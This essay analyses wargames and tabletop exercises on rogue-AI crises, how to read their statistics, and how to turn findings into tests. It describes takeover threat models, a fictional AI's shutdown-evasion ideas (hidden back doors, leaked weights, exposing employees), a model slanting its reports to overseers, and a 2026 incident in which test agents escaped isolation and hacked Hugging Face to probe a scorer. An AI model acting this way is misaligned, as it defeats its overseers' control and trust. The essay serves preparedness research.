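Correctly attributing the attack to a rogue AI would not tell players who had built or owned the agents or whether the attack was an accident, and they wanted to know both. The agents might have escaped from a Chinese laboratory, an American company or a criminal group that had stolen a model. If a Chinese company had lost control of them by mistake, Washington would have to cooperate closely with a government it also held responsible.

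### What the players wanted, and where they disagreed

By the second turn, many players thought that existing capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. Their requests included the following:

| Request | What it was for | Runs in which players raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted shutdown of machines and infrastructure, with the companies that make and run them | Stopping the spread without switching everything off | All four |
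| Rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks | Finding the culprit and designing countermeasures | All four |
| Ways to attack the rogue AI | Options from isolating one data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons | All four |
| Backups for finance, food, health care and other essential systems | Restarting services that the AI had compromised | All four |
| A private channel to China about rogue AI | Building familiarity before a crisis | All four |
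| A plan for communicating with the public | Preventing panic and guiding people's actions | Two |
| Communications that the AI could not compromise | Coordinating everything else | One |

The number of runs in which an issue comes up is a poor guide to its importance. Only one group noticed that a rogue AI spreading through the world's networks would probably have compromised the telephones too. But without secure communications, officials couldn't coordinate a shutdown or call Beijing.

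Shutting down only the dangerous machines was hard. Players didn't know which systems were in use across the country or which were most vulnerable, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's existing list of critical sectors. The government would also need the cooperation of foreign manufacturers, which make many of the robots. Some players wanted physical switches inside the machines, since an AI that had taken over a robot might ignore a remote command. In two runs, players worried about the security and civil-rights risks of building such switches into so many networked products.

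Players disagreed most sharply about the role of ordinary citizens. Some thought people should help defend the country, possibly by destroying robots and other machines that might be dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Neither of the two groups that discussed this reached agreement. Players were also unsure whether the government should have its own team to analyse AI models or rely on AI companies, which employ most of the experts. In every run, at least some players argued that the country should keep developing AI for cyberdefence during the emergency.

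A list like this helps a government find gaps but does little to help it set priorities. The note-takers were looking for capabilities and playbooks, and no player had to give up one item to get another. A facilitator could give each department ten units of money and price the items differently. If secure communications cost six units and backups for hospitals cost seven, the players would have to choose between them.

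### What the design could not test

RAND's writers gave the agents the ability to carry out the attack and decided how far they had spread. The players' pessimism is therefore partly a response to the scenario, and isn't evidence that a real AI could do the same. The fictional agents were far more capable than the real agents of early 2026, which METR thought a determined company could shut down.

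The second turn also told players who had attacked them, which they had been paralysed by not knowing in the first. Real intelligence is rarely so conclusive. One agency might put the chance of a rogue AI at 70% while another blamed China, and the AI might have planted evidence against China. The exercise shows that officials want to know who attacked them, but not what they would do if the answer stayed uncertain for a month.

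No one played the AI, and it sent no messages or demands. Players wanted to better understand what might motivate such a system and how to communicate with it, but they had no way to test their ideas during the exercise. Someone playing the AI might have offered to restore the water supply if the AI was left alone, or threatened hospitals if anyone cut the power to its servers. The principals would then have had to decide whether they could bargain with it.

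Because RAND wrote both turns in advance, the players also had no opponent who could counter their recommendations. A group could order a nationwide shutdown without finding out whether manufacturers could be reached. Smith and colleagues planned further runs in which players might have a way to attribute the attack quickly, better-protected infrastructure or a draft playbook to criticise. Giving only some groups fast attribution, with the rest of the scenario unchanged, would test whether it improves decisions as much as players expect.

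### Other crises, other sticking points

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions that RAND held of another scenario, Cyber Surprise. In the scenario, China develops an AI that repairs software flaws so quickly that American spies lose access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American industry and Taiwan. The evidence points towards Beijing, but the cause could also be an AI beyond its operators' control or a third party.

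Many players wanted to escalate anyway. They argued for sabotaging the Chinese system or using the remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested intelligence operations to obtain the model. So uncertainty doesn't necessarily make officials cautious. However, in this scenario China had gained an alarming advantage before the attacks, which gave players a reason to act against it whoever had launched them.

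Attribution can also be slow when the attacker is a human government. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which China exploits Americans' anger about AI, first through propaganda and then through physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players again struggled to identify the culprit and respond in time, although China used mostly familiar methods. The Two Moonshots scenario had no attack to attribute. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players' advice depended on whether they believed claims about AGI from China and an American company, and on whether they feared losing to China more than they feared the technology. A government that could examine AI systems quickly and independently would be better placed in all of these crises.

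European officials got stuck at an earlier point. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials per session played cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, an advanced government-funded model, for large-scale cyberattacks.

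The officials debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis or a more routine problem. In Robot Insurgency, 26 people had died before the meeting began, so it was already clear that this was a national crisis. Designers who want to know when a government would start to act should therefore open the scenario with ambiguous signs rather than a catastrophe.

Because FlowGPT was publicly funded, acting against its developer also meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. The officials had no trustworthy way to check the developer's account of the risks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, which anyone could download and run. This was a good use of a second turn because the government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company, as it had tried to do in its first response. But the sessions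 were about criminals misusing a model, so they don't show how the same cabinets would handle a model that pursued its own goals.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, ran a simulation with a more ambiguous opening. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), its report on the exercise, describes how the session in Washington on 8 April 2025 began with unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Signs of foreign interference followed, then weaknesses in infrastructure and a hint that China might have discovered AGI. Participants played the CIA, the State Department and other American bodies, as well as foreign actors such as China. Nobody played China in Robot Insurgency, so players could only guess how Beijing would react to a request for help.

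One participant, Peter Huang, said afterward that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these situations. This was his impression, and the institute published no record of the decisions that others could use to check it. Some preparation had begun. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* reported that in June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA brought together more than 50 experts for four hours to help develop a playbook for AI security incidents. But that exercise concerned a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system, not an AI that had escaped its operators' control.

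AI companies now rehearse such events too. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which cites reporting by Axios. The companies are also reportedly planning how to educate Congress after a major incident. If companies and governments rehearse separately, each may assume that the other will decide whether to shut a system down.

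### Checking the requests at a desk

The European officials wanted clear triggers, fixed in advance, for when an AI incident becomes a national emergency. A year earlier, RAND researchers Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) had identified the same gap without running a game. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, they found no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response and no shared framework for recognising the warning signs. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Henri van Soest and Sana Zakaria, two of the European report's four authors, had worked on the earlier study, so the two reports don't independently confirm each other. The exercise does add an example of senior officials losing time because they had no threshold.

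Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and protect whistleblowers. These measures would take effect much earlier in a crisis than most of the Robot Insurgency requests. A worried engineer's report might reach officials while the model was still running in one company's data centres, when isolating it would be far easier.

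A desk study can test whether the players' proposed weapons would work in a crisis that has already gone global. Michael Vermeer, a co-author of the Robot Insurgency report, examined three options that the United States might be able to use quickly and alone: electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and specialised AI that hunts the rogue system (*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, 2025).

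To create the pulses, the United States would detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground. At full strength, about 50,000 volts per metre, a pulse would induce 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long, enough to destroy some small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field tenfold, which would reduce that to about 50 volts, and large data centres may have similar protection. One explosion would also produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The number needed to cover a tenth of the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land is therefore

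0.10 × 150,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 detonations

with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Fewer would be enough if the targets were only data centres. The plan makes sense only if the pulses damage the AI's hardware, enough warheads are available, the AI suffers more than the people fighting it, and other nuclear powers don't retaliate. Vermeer notes that without prior communication the explosions would look like the start of a nuclear war. They would also make it very hard to get the Chinese cooperation that players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency considered vital.

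Shutting down the internet could slow a rogue AI's spread, but a complete shutdown is unlikely to succeed because the network is so redundant and widely distributed. Even a partial shutdown would severely disrupt essential services. Using specialised AI against the rogue one might do less collateral damage, but this option remains speculative, and the specialised AI could itself get out of control. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, so preventing such a crisis and coordinating with other countries beforehand matter most. He deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, so his conclusion doesn't apply to a rogue AI confined to one building.

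Shutting down an AI is difficult even on a company's own servers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that companies can turn off individual servers, but their strongest systems run across many computers and have no single off switch. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has been working towards fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems. These could stop agents on OpenAI's own servers before a cabinet had time to meet, but they wouldn't necessarily reach a copy running on someone else's computers, which is the situation the principals faced in Robot Insurgency.

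Gruetzemacher (2026), co-creator of Intelligence Rising, divides the work after a loss of control into response (containing the AI and neutralising the threat) and resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions to limit the harm). A designer could rerun Robot Insurgency with the same division, giving one group better ways to attack the AI and another group working backups for water, power and hospitals. Both groups would receive Vermeer's estimates on a briefing card, and the note-taker would record whether the group with backups was more willing to shut down infected systems.

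## Judging what a set of games shows

Suppose a company has run the board exercise four times with different directors each time, and no board restored the older model. The company's head of risk wants to report that boards won't shut down a misbehaving AI model once hospitals depend on it. She first needs to find out how much of the result came from the directors and how much four runs can show.

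### What the players decided and what the designer decided

A simple check is to ask what would have had to change for the game to end differently. If the directors voted to wait because their briefing said that restoring the old model would disrupt hospitals for six weeks, the six weeks is an assumption built into the game, but the vote shows how at least those directors respond to it. If two of the boards voted to restore the old model and the facilitator ruled that the attempt failed, those two runs are evidence that boards will act, the opposite of what the head of risk wanted to write.

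Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise were almost certain to want faster attribution, because RAND had withheld the attacker's identity. Their finding that the best responses to China and to a rogue AI were incompatible is more informative, although RAND had also drafted the courses of action they discussed.

The cause of a result is sometimes unclear. In almost every game of Intelligence Rising, at least one actor championed AI safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that this could reflect the players' own views or a cynical attempt to gain soft power, which helps a team win. A facilitator could ask the players about their motives in the debrief, or run some games in which championing safety earns no soft power.

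The same facilitators noticed that players acting as the Chinese government tended to prioritize aligned AI, so the games that China won were often among the safer ones. They also write that they have become more willing over the years to accept China winning an AI race, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. But their players were mostly young, educated and affluent people in Europe and North America, so the pattern shows how those players imagine the Chinese government and is poor evidence of how it would behave.

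### What four runs can rule out

Now suppose that the four runs of the board exercise were independent, meaning that they had nothing in common except the game itself. If an event has probability p in each run, the chance of never seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often reject any value of p that would make such a result less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

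For four runs, this is about 53%. Even if boards playing this game restored the model 53% of the time, the company would still see four runs in a row without a restoration about one time in 20. The same reasoning applies in reverse to an outcome that occurs in every run.

| Independent runs | If it never happened, its rate could be as high as | If it always happened, its rate could be as low as |
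|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 78% | 22% |
| 4 | 53% | 47% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 43 | 7% | 93% |
| 299 | 1% | 99% |

Results between these extremes are just as imprecise. One of the four Robot Insurgency groups asked for communications that the AI could not compromise. By the same standard, the share of similar groups that would do the same could be from about 1% to 75%.

More runs narrow the range of the estimate, but only for the game as designed. If the designer gave directors no way to contact an outside expert, no board would contact one in 400 runs. The company could then put the rate of such contact below 1%, even though a real director could simply phone an expert.

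### When the runs share people

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising recall no team delaying the launch of a transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. If all 43 games had offered that choice and had been independent, the rate of such delays in the game would probably be at most 7%. But not quite all the games offered it, and the games had a lot in common, so the upper limit should be higher.

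Three people ran the 43 games, some of them jointly. Shahar Avin facilitated 20, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15. All three had helped create the game and co-wrote the paper about it. They regularly exchanged lessons, so their reflections are not independent, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. They also ruled differently on some important questions, including how safe an advanced AI turned out to be.

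The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not facilitated any of the games and tried to make the reflections more systematic. He gave each facilitator a summary of the forms from that person's own games. Each facilitator then listed answers to three questions alone, and afterward the three facilitators sorted the answers together. This was a sensible precaution, but it could not remove the influence of years of discussion among the facilitators.

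The written evidence was also limited. The facilitators had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games and had written reports to clients for about a quarter of them, so a phrase such as "in most games" depends partly on memory. If the head of risk counted only the 17 games with forms, an event that never occurred in them could still have a true rate of 16%. Those games may not be typical either, because filling in the form was voluntary.

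The players also had a lot in common. The team recruited groups largely by word of mouth, mostly among people interested in AI strategy and AI risk. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on those risks. Of the 35 games held at least partly in person, 21 were in Britain, seven were in the United States, and none were in China, one of the two countries at the centre of the game.

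A rough correction shows how much shared facilitators can matter. Statisticians use it for surveys that question several people from the same household, whose answers tend to be similar:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of runs, m the number per facilitator, and r the correlation between two runs with the same facilitator. Nobody has measured r for Intelligence Rising. If r were 0.2 and each facilitator had run a third of the games, the 43 games would count as about 12 independent ones, and the 7% limit would rise to about 23%. If each facilitator always produced the same result, the games would count as only three, and the limit would be 63%.

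The formula doesn't correct for anything that all the games share, such as the rules and the kind of player, and more games by the same team wouldn't help with that. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore want other teams to develop and run their own games, and to compare lessons with games in other parts of the world. A company with a budget for eight board exercises would probably learn more by paying two unconnected designers for four each than one designer for all eight.

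### Two variants, one game each

It is hard to compare two versions of a game when each has been played only once. In single games of two AI Futures variants, people won easily when the American government was unusually worried and competent, and the AIs won easily when the Chinese government was.

If the variant made no difference and either side was equally likely to win any game, this pair of results would come up a quarter of the time. If people instead had a 90% chance of winning the American version and a 10% chance of winning the Chinese one, the same pair would come up 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The results are about three times as likely under the second hypothesis, so someone who began by considering the two equally likely could reasonably move to about 76% confidence in the second.

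That is some evidence, but each game had a new roll for the AI's goals, and a friendlier AI in the American version could have produced the same contrast. A designer who wants to test the variants should give the AI the same goals in both and run each at least three times. If people then won all three games of one version and lost all three of the other, luck would be a poor explanation, because three wins placed at random among six games would all fall in a given version only one time in 20.

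### Which way the biases push

Every game simplifies, and it often helps to know whether a simplification makes the outcome look safer or more dangerous than it would be in reality.

| Feature of the game | Makes the outcome look | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A person plays the AI | Safer | The player misses moves that a more capable system would find |
| Leaders are unusually worried and competent | Safer | They agree to pauses that real leaders might refuse |
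| The designer fixes rapid AI progress | More dangerous | Governments can't catch up, and players can't discover that progress is slower |
| Months or years pass in half an hour | More dangerous | Players have no time to commission a study or change their minds overnight |
| Players already worry about AI | Usually more dangerous | They expect a catastrophe and may play rivals as reckless |
| Losing costs the players nothing | More dangerous | They take risks that real leaders might not |

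Nobody knows how large each effect is, so listing three or four that make games too pessimistic and two that make them too optimistic doesn't show that games are too pessimistic overall. Some effects can also work in both directions, since worried players may expect the worst of others but work unusually hard for safety themselves.

The table is more useful for checking one finding at a time. A result is stronger if it appeared despite a bias against it. For example, people who worry about AI should be more willing than a typical executive to delay a dangerous launch, yet no team in Intelligence Rising did so. This is more striking than it would be with indifferent players, but the lack of real consequences weakens the finding.

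In the American version of the AI Futures game, the leaders were capable and a person played the AI. Both conditions favoured the humans, so their easy victory is weak evidence that a pause would work. The AIs' victory in the Chinese version is more informative because they won even though a person played them there too, but that game left very little time to stop them.

The good endings in Intelligence Rising have a similar problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that games often went better when players paused development before AI reached human level, but they call such caution "perhaps less realistic". These games are better read as evidence that an early pause would help if governments agreed to one, not that the world will pause in time. Even the claim that a pause would help depends on how the facilitators decided whether the AI was safe.

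### Moves that nobody made

Something may also be missing from a set of games because the players didn't think of it. One reader of *AI 2027* objected that Agent-4, the story's misaligned AI, could have tried to avoid being shut down by hiding a back door in the company's network, letting a competitor steal its weights in a way it could deny, or leaking embarrassing facts about the employees who wanted to stop it.

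One of the scenario's writers replied that none of this had happened in the team's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. He agreed that the strategies were plausible but doubted that all of them were low-risk. He called the objection the best the team had received. The team later used the idea of stolen weights in its scenario about competing AIs.

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 exercises. If none of 25 runs had included a plan involving stolen weights, the formula would give an upper limit of 11% on how often such players think of the plan, not on how often an AI would use it. A capable AI might consider the plan every time and reject it only when the risk of discovery was too high.

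Note-takers can estimate how much a set of games has missed by listing the AI player's moves and counting those that appear only once. Suppose four runs of the board exercise produce 40 moves, 12 of them of a kind that appears only once. The chance that the next move will be a new kind is then about 12/40, or 30%, under a method devised by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, so the designer should expect more surprises from further runs. If only one move in 40 is unique, this group of players has probably run out of ideas, and it would be better to bring in someone different, such as a professional fraud investigator.

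### How well role-play predicts

Researchers have compared role-play with real outcomes, though not for AI. The main experiments are by Kesten Green. His paper *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. One was a pay dispute between nurses and hospital managers. Groups of five students played two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Each student read one role and then a description of the dispute. The groups negotiated in character, typically for 45 minutes to an hour, then chose the option on a list that matched their decision. Of the 22 groups, 18 chose what had actually happened.

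Other people, mostly students, read about the conflicts and predicted the outcomes unaided. Green also emailed 558 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, and 21 of them made predictions. Across the six conflicts, the role-plays were right 64% of the time on average, the game theorists 37% and the unaided group 28%. Picking an option at random would have been right 27% of the time.

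Commentators suggested that game theorists might do better with some kinds of conflict. Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that their concerns did not threaten his conclusion. He then tested the suggestion in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005) by adding three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to predict. One was a 1975 dispute in which Iraq and Syria moved towards war over the water of the Euphrates.

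| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football pay dispute | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel company investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee's grievance over pay | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
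| Euphrates water dispute | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role-play beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen once in 256 times. Role-play also did better than people expected. Before hearing the results, 77 academics, students and practitioners made guesses, with medians of 40% for role-play and 50% for game theorists.

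The table leaves out one of the original six conflicts, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a controversial drug. Game theorists had done better than role-players on it, by 84% to 76%. Green followed an argument by J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, and removed it because the board faced no opposing party. This was reasonable, since Green wanted to study conflicts. Putting it back would give averages of about 37% for game theorists and 63% for role-players, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the removal.

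Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued that the design of the first study had favoured game theory, so role-play's real advantage was probably larger. However, Armstrong was not neutral, because he and his colleagues had collected much of the role-play data that Green used.

Green acknowledges several limits. Eight conflicts is a small sample, and running 105 role-plays of them does not make it larger for the purpose of generalising to other conflicts. He found no evidence that the game theorists had built formal models, so the experiments tested their judgement more than their theory. For six of the eight conflicts, he or others compiled the list of options after the conflict was over, so the list included something close to the right answer, which nobody can guarantee for an AI takeover.

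A single role-play was also wrong nearly four times in ten, but the most common result for each conflict was right in seven of the eight. The exception was the artists' protest, in which the government gave in to the artists. Only four of 14 groups predicted that, so more runs would have made the wrong answer look more certain. Most of the other groups did choose something fairly close.

These results are mildly encouraging for the board exercise, which, like the nurses' dispute, involves a few people with conflicting interests who must settle a definite question. The company may not need real directors, because Green's students predicted well in roles they had never held. His thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found that expertise did not appear to affect accuracy, and that forecasters who drew systematically on similar past conflicts were right 45% of the time. Where such cases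 exist, that method is a cheaper alternative. But Green's students all played people, so none of these experiments included a counterpart to the company's AI model.

### A warning about bombing North Vietnam

Accurate predictions are no help if the people in charge reject them. During the Vietnam War, high-ranking American officers used role-play to test the strategy of bombing North Vietnam. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Role playing as a forecasting tool*, the exercise indicated that not bombing would work better than either limited or full-scale bombing. The administration ignored the result and went ahead with the bombing, which did not make North Vietnam give up the war.

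Something similar happened to a New Zealand electricity company, Contact Energy, when the government split up its state-owned competitor in 1999. Contact's executives played the managers of the rival firms in a series of trading simulations. The behaviour in the role-play was so different from what they expected that they ignored it. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise had predicted the future, "as we were to find out to our cost".

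These stories show that a sponsor can dismiss a game for contradicting what everyone believes, which is when a game can be most useful. They are much weaker evidence that games are usually right. Nobody can observe how the war would have gone without bombing. Advocates of role-play also have little reason to retell a game's false alarms, so if ten games gave warnings and only three proved correct, those three would be the famous ones.

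A sponsor can guard against both mistakes by writing down beforehand what result would change the plan. The company's chief executive might commit to drafting a shutdown rule if at least two of the four boards wait more than a week. That would make it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result afterward, or to seize on a dramatic one the company had never thought important.

### Finding gaps without estimating odds

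Many people who run these exercises would say that most of this arithmetic is irrelevant to their purpose. Girven describes the goal of RAND's AGI exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". Panda and Reddie distinguish games that explore a new problem from games that designers plan to repeat in order to draw inferences. They argue that when players go through a game only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why people reach their decisions. An analyst might learn which intelligence reports a team disregards, or whether working in a group makes its members more aggressive. The debrief is essential because players explain their reasoning there.

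A single run is enough to reveal a gap or a new option if someone can confirm it outside the game. For example, only one Robot Insurgency group worried about compromised telephones, but an engineer can check which emergency lines depend on vulnerable networks.

The defence is less convincing when designers use games to support broader conclusions. A government that finds 20 gaps and has money to close five needs some idea of which are most likely to matter, and it can't get that from the games. Smith and colleagues are careful to leave judgements about the best policies until RAND has run a single scenario often enough to identify trends.

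The facilitators of Intelligence Rising say that running the game has made them significantly more concerned about the consequences of an AI race, particularly direct military conflict. Their games may have shown them a path to war that they had underestimated, and others can assess whether that path is plausible. But seeing it recur in a game they designed is not a reason to think it more likely in the real world. One of the game's stated purposes is also to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so if players leave more worried, that may show only that the game is persuasive.

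The company's head of risk can apply the same standard to her own report:

| What happened in the four runs | What she can write | What she should leave out |
|---|---|---|
| No board got the old model back | Under the conditions we set, our directors found no workable way to restore it | Boards will not shut down a model that hospitals depend on |
| One director asked whether the hospitals could work without the model, and nobody knew | We don't know whether the hospitals have a manual fallback, and should ask them this week | Only a quarter of boards would think to ask |
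| The person playing the model never threatened the directors | We have not tested how directors respond to threats | The model is unlikely to make threats |

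## Turning findings into tests and checking them against incidents

The company that ran the board exercise knows how its directors behaved with one model in one scenario. Next year it will have a newer model and probably a few new directors. It can't repeat the exercise every time something changes, but it can turn some of what it learned into tests that engineers run every few months.

To make a scenario step testable, someone has to restate it as a claim that could be false and decide beforehand what would count against it. Here are three steps of the six-step chain, with invented thresholds:

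| Step | Claim | What would count against it | Test or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests miss the unwanted goal | The safety team would approve a model that had picked up an unwanted goal | The team finds the goal in nearly every model that colleagues have secretly given one | A blind trial with ten altered models and ten ordinary ones |
| Leaders come to rely on the model's advice | Over several months, the model can shift executives' decisions towards its own goal without their noticing | Executives who use the model decide much as others do, and notice when its advice is slanted | No good test; a log of advice that executives followed without checking is a partial substitute |
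| Reversal fails | Once hospitals depend on the successor, the company can't restore the old model within three days | The company manages it in a drill and the hospitals keep working | A yearly drill, starting with one hospital |

The blind trial needs to include ordinary models because a team that flagged every model would also find all ten planted goals. Even with ordinary models included, a team that found all ten could still be missing up to 26% of such goals, by the same arithmetic as for repeated games. Goals that colleagues plant may also be easier to find than goals that training produces by accident. Missing six of the ten would be much clearer evidence, and it would support the claim.

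In the restoration drill, someone should use a computer that the successor can't reach to check which model is running, since the successor runs the company's monitoring. The drill shows whether the engineers can restore the old model, but an exercise is still needed to explore whether the board would tell them to.

A test of the model's own abilities should also say what the model already has. Musheno wants evaluators to specify six things:

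- the harmful outcome and the point at which it becomes feasible
- the actor, and the resources it starts with
- the obstacle that the model removes or weakens
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
- the human interventions and physical constraints that remain
- whether the same ability also helps defenders.

The successor carries out the last step of the chain, and it starts with control of the monitoring. A mediocre score on a hacking benchmark would therefore be less reassuring for the successor than for a model that had to break in from outside.

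### Why influence is hard to test

Existing persuasion tests can show whether people change their minds after reading a model's arguments. Musheno points out that AI can produce propaganda at scale, but that political influence also requires an audience and access to the platforms that reach it. A model that advises an executive already has an audience. A test for this case would have to measure the effect of a long working relationship, in which the model gives good advice on many small matters before slanting its advice on an important one.

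Manipulation is hard to test for because good advice also changes people's minds. If a finance director cancels a project after reading the model's analysis, an evaluator can't tell whether the model manipulated her until it's clear whether cancelling was the right decision, which may take years.

The company also has too few executives for a reliable comparison. Suppose six use the model, six don't, and each makes ten comparable decisions. If 60% of the decisions in the first group favour the model's goal, compared with 50% in the second, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size, the company would need nearly 400 decisions in each group, and more if each person's decisions tend to be similar.

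A realistic test would also require letting a model try to manipulate people who control real money. Warning them would put them on their guard, and the model might recognise the test.

The company could test the executives' vigilance instead. With their general consent, an auditor could occasionally slip a slanted recommendation into low-stakes advice and count how many the executives catch. This would not measure the model's skill at misleading them, but if they caught only two in twenty, even a model with little skill could probably do it.

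### Two methods for finding weak points

The chain's author may have overlooked a step or a safeguard, and two published methods can help find what is missing. The Loss of Control Playbook, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, focuses on what deployers can decide today: the deployment context (what the model is for and where it runs), the model's affordances (the tools and resources it can use) and its permissions (what it may do with them). The playbook sets aside the model's abilities and tendencies because researchers don't yet understand well enough how these contribute to loss of control.

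A company following the playbook first decides whether the context is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure or AI research, and traces how one failure could spread to other systems. For each affordance, the company asks whether the task requires it and lists every action the affordance would make possible, including harmful ones. It then limits the model's permissions to what the task needs. Stix and colleagues add that a future model might manipulate users into granting it more permissions.

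That warning is the part most relevant to the six-step chain. The model never had permission to change its successor's instructions. Managers it had influenced made the change, so restricting the model's permissions further would not have helped. The company could require approval for such changes from a second team that doesn't take advice from the model.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, comes from safety-critical engineering. As Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, explain, it treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as intended. The analysis has four steps:

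1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who gives orders, who or what carries them out, and how information comes back.
3. Look for unsafe control actions, such as an order that comes too late or not at all.
4. Work out what could cause each one, checking every part of the control structure in turn.

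In the board exercise, the board is the controller, and the engineers who would restore the old model are the actuator, the part that carries out orders. The successor is the process the board is trying to control, and the monitoring reports are the sensor. One unsafe control action is that the board never orders the restoration. This might happen because the reports look normal, and they might look normal because the successor produces them. The remedy is to give the board a source of information that doesn't pass through the successor.

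The playbook is easier to use when a company is about to give a model a new tool. STPA takes more work but is better at revealing slow or misleading information in a system that people already rely on. Neither method covers the whole chain. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment. Barrett and colleagues worked through only a simple control system in normal operation, and have yet to deal fully with groups of agents, AI that improves itself, or control shared between people and AI. It is also unclear whether their framework would work for a superhuman AI.

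### Rerunning a scenario with one change

Rerunning an exercise can also test its findings. Smith and colleagues propose rerunning Robot Insurgency with the fast attribution that players had wanted, partly to learn which capabilities are most worth developing.

To make this a simple experiment, RAND could recruit eight similar groups and give four of them, chosen at random, a first-turn card saying that a rogue AI launched the attack. The briefing, facilitator and options would be the same for all eight groups. The original four runs differed too much from one another to serve as the comparison group.

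The researchers would also have to choose the result to measure before anyone played, such as whether a group asks Beijing for help before moving any military forces. If all four groups with the card did so and none of the others did, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a random division of the eight groups would produce that split only one time in 70. If three groups with the card did so and one without it did, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Eight runs can therefore detect only a very large effect.

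A card that is always right also makes the capability look better than it would be. In a third set of runs, the card could give a 70% chance that an AI was responsible, and it could be wrong in some of them. Fast attribution might then lead a group to commit too early. None of these runs would show whether anyone can build the capability, but real incidents provide some evidence.

### The Hugging Face incident

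In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. Readers can trace who knew what and when from OpenAI's own accounts, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people understood |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents that should have been isolated exchange messages and reach the internet | One OpenAI team notices, but the leaders who handle the July alarm don't know how significant it is |
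| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff trace it to the test and advise that there is no need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have compromised an internal system and repairs it | Tests resume on 7 July, and agents are exchanging messages again the next day |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI doesn't know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | It knows that AI agents were responsible, but not whose model they used |
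| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | It wants to know whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| 20 July | The two companies compare notes after a new alert at OpenAI | OpenAI realises that its own agents were involved |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. Early accounts had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test answers, but METR found that the agents already had a way to produce them. According to OpenAI, the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

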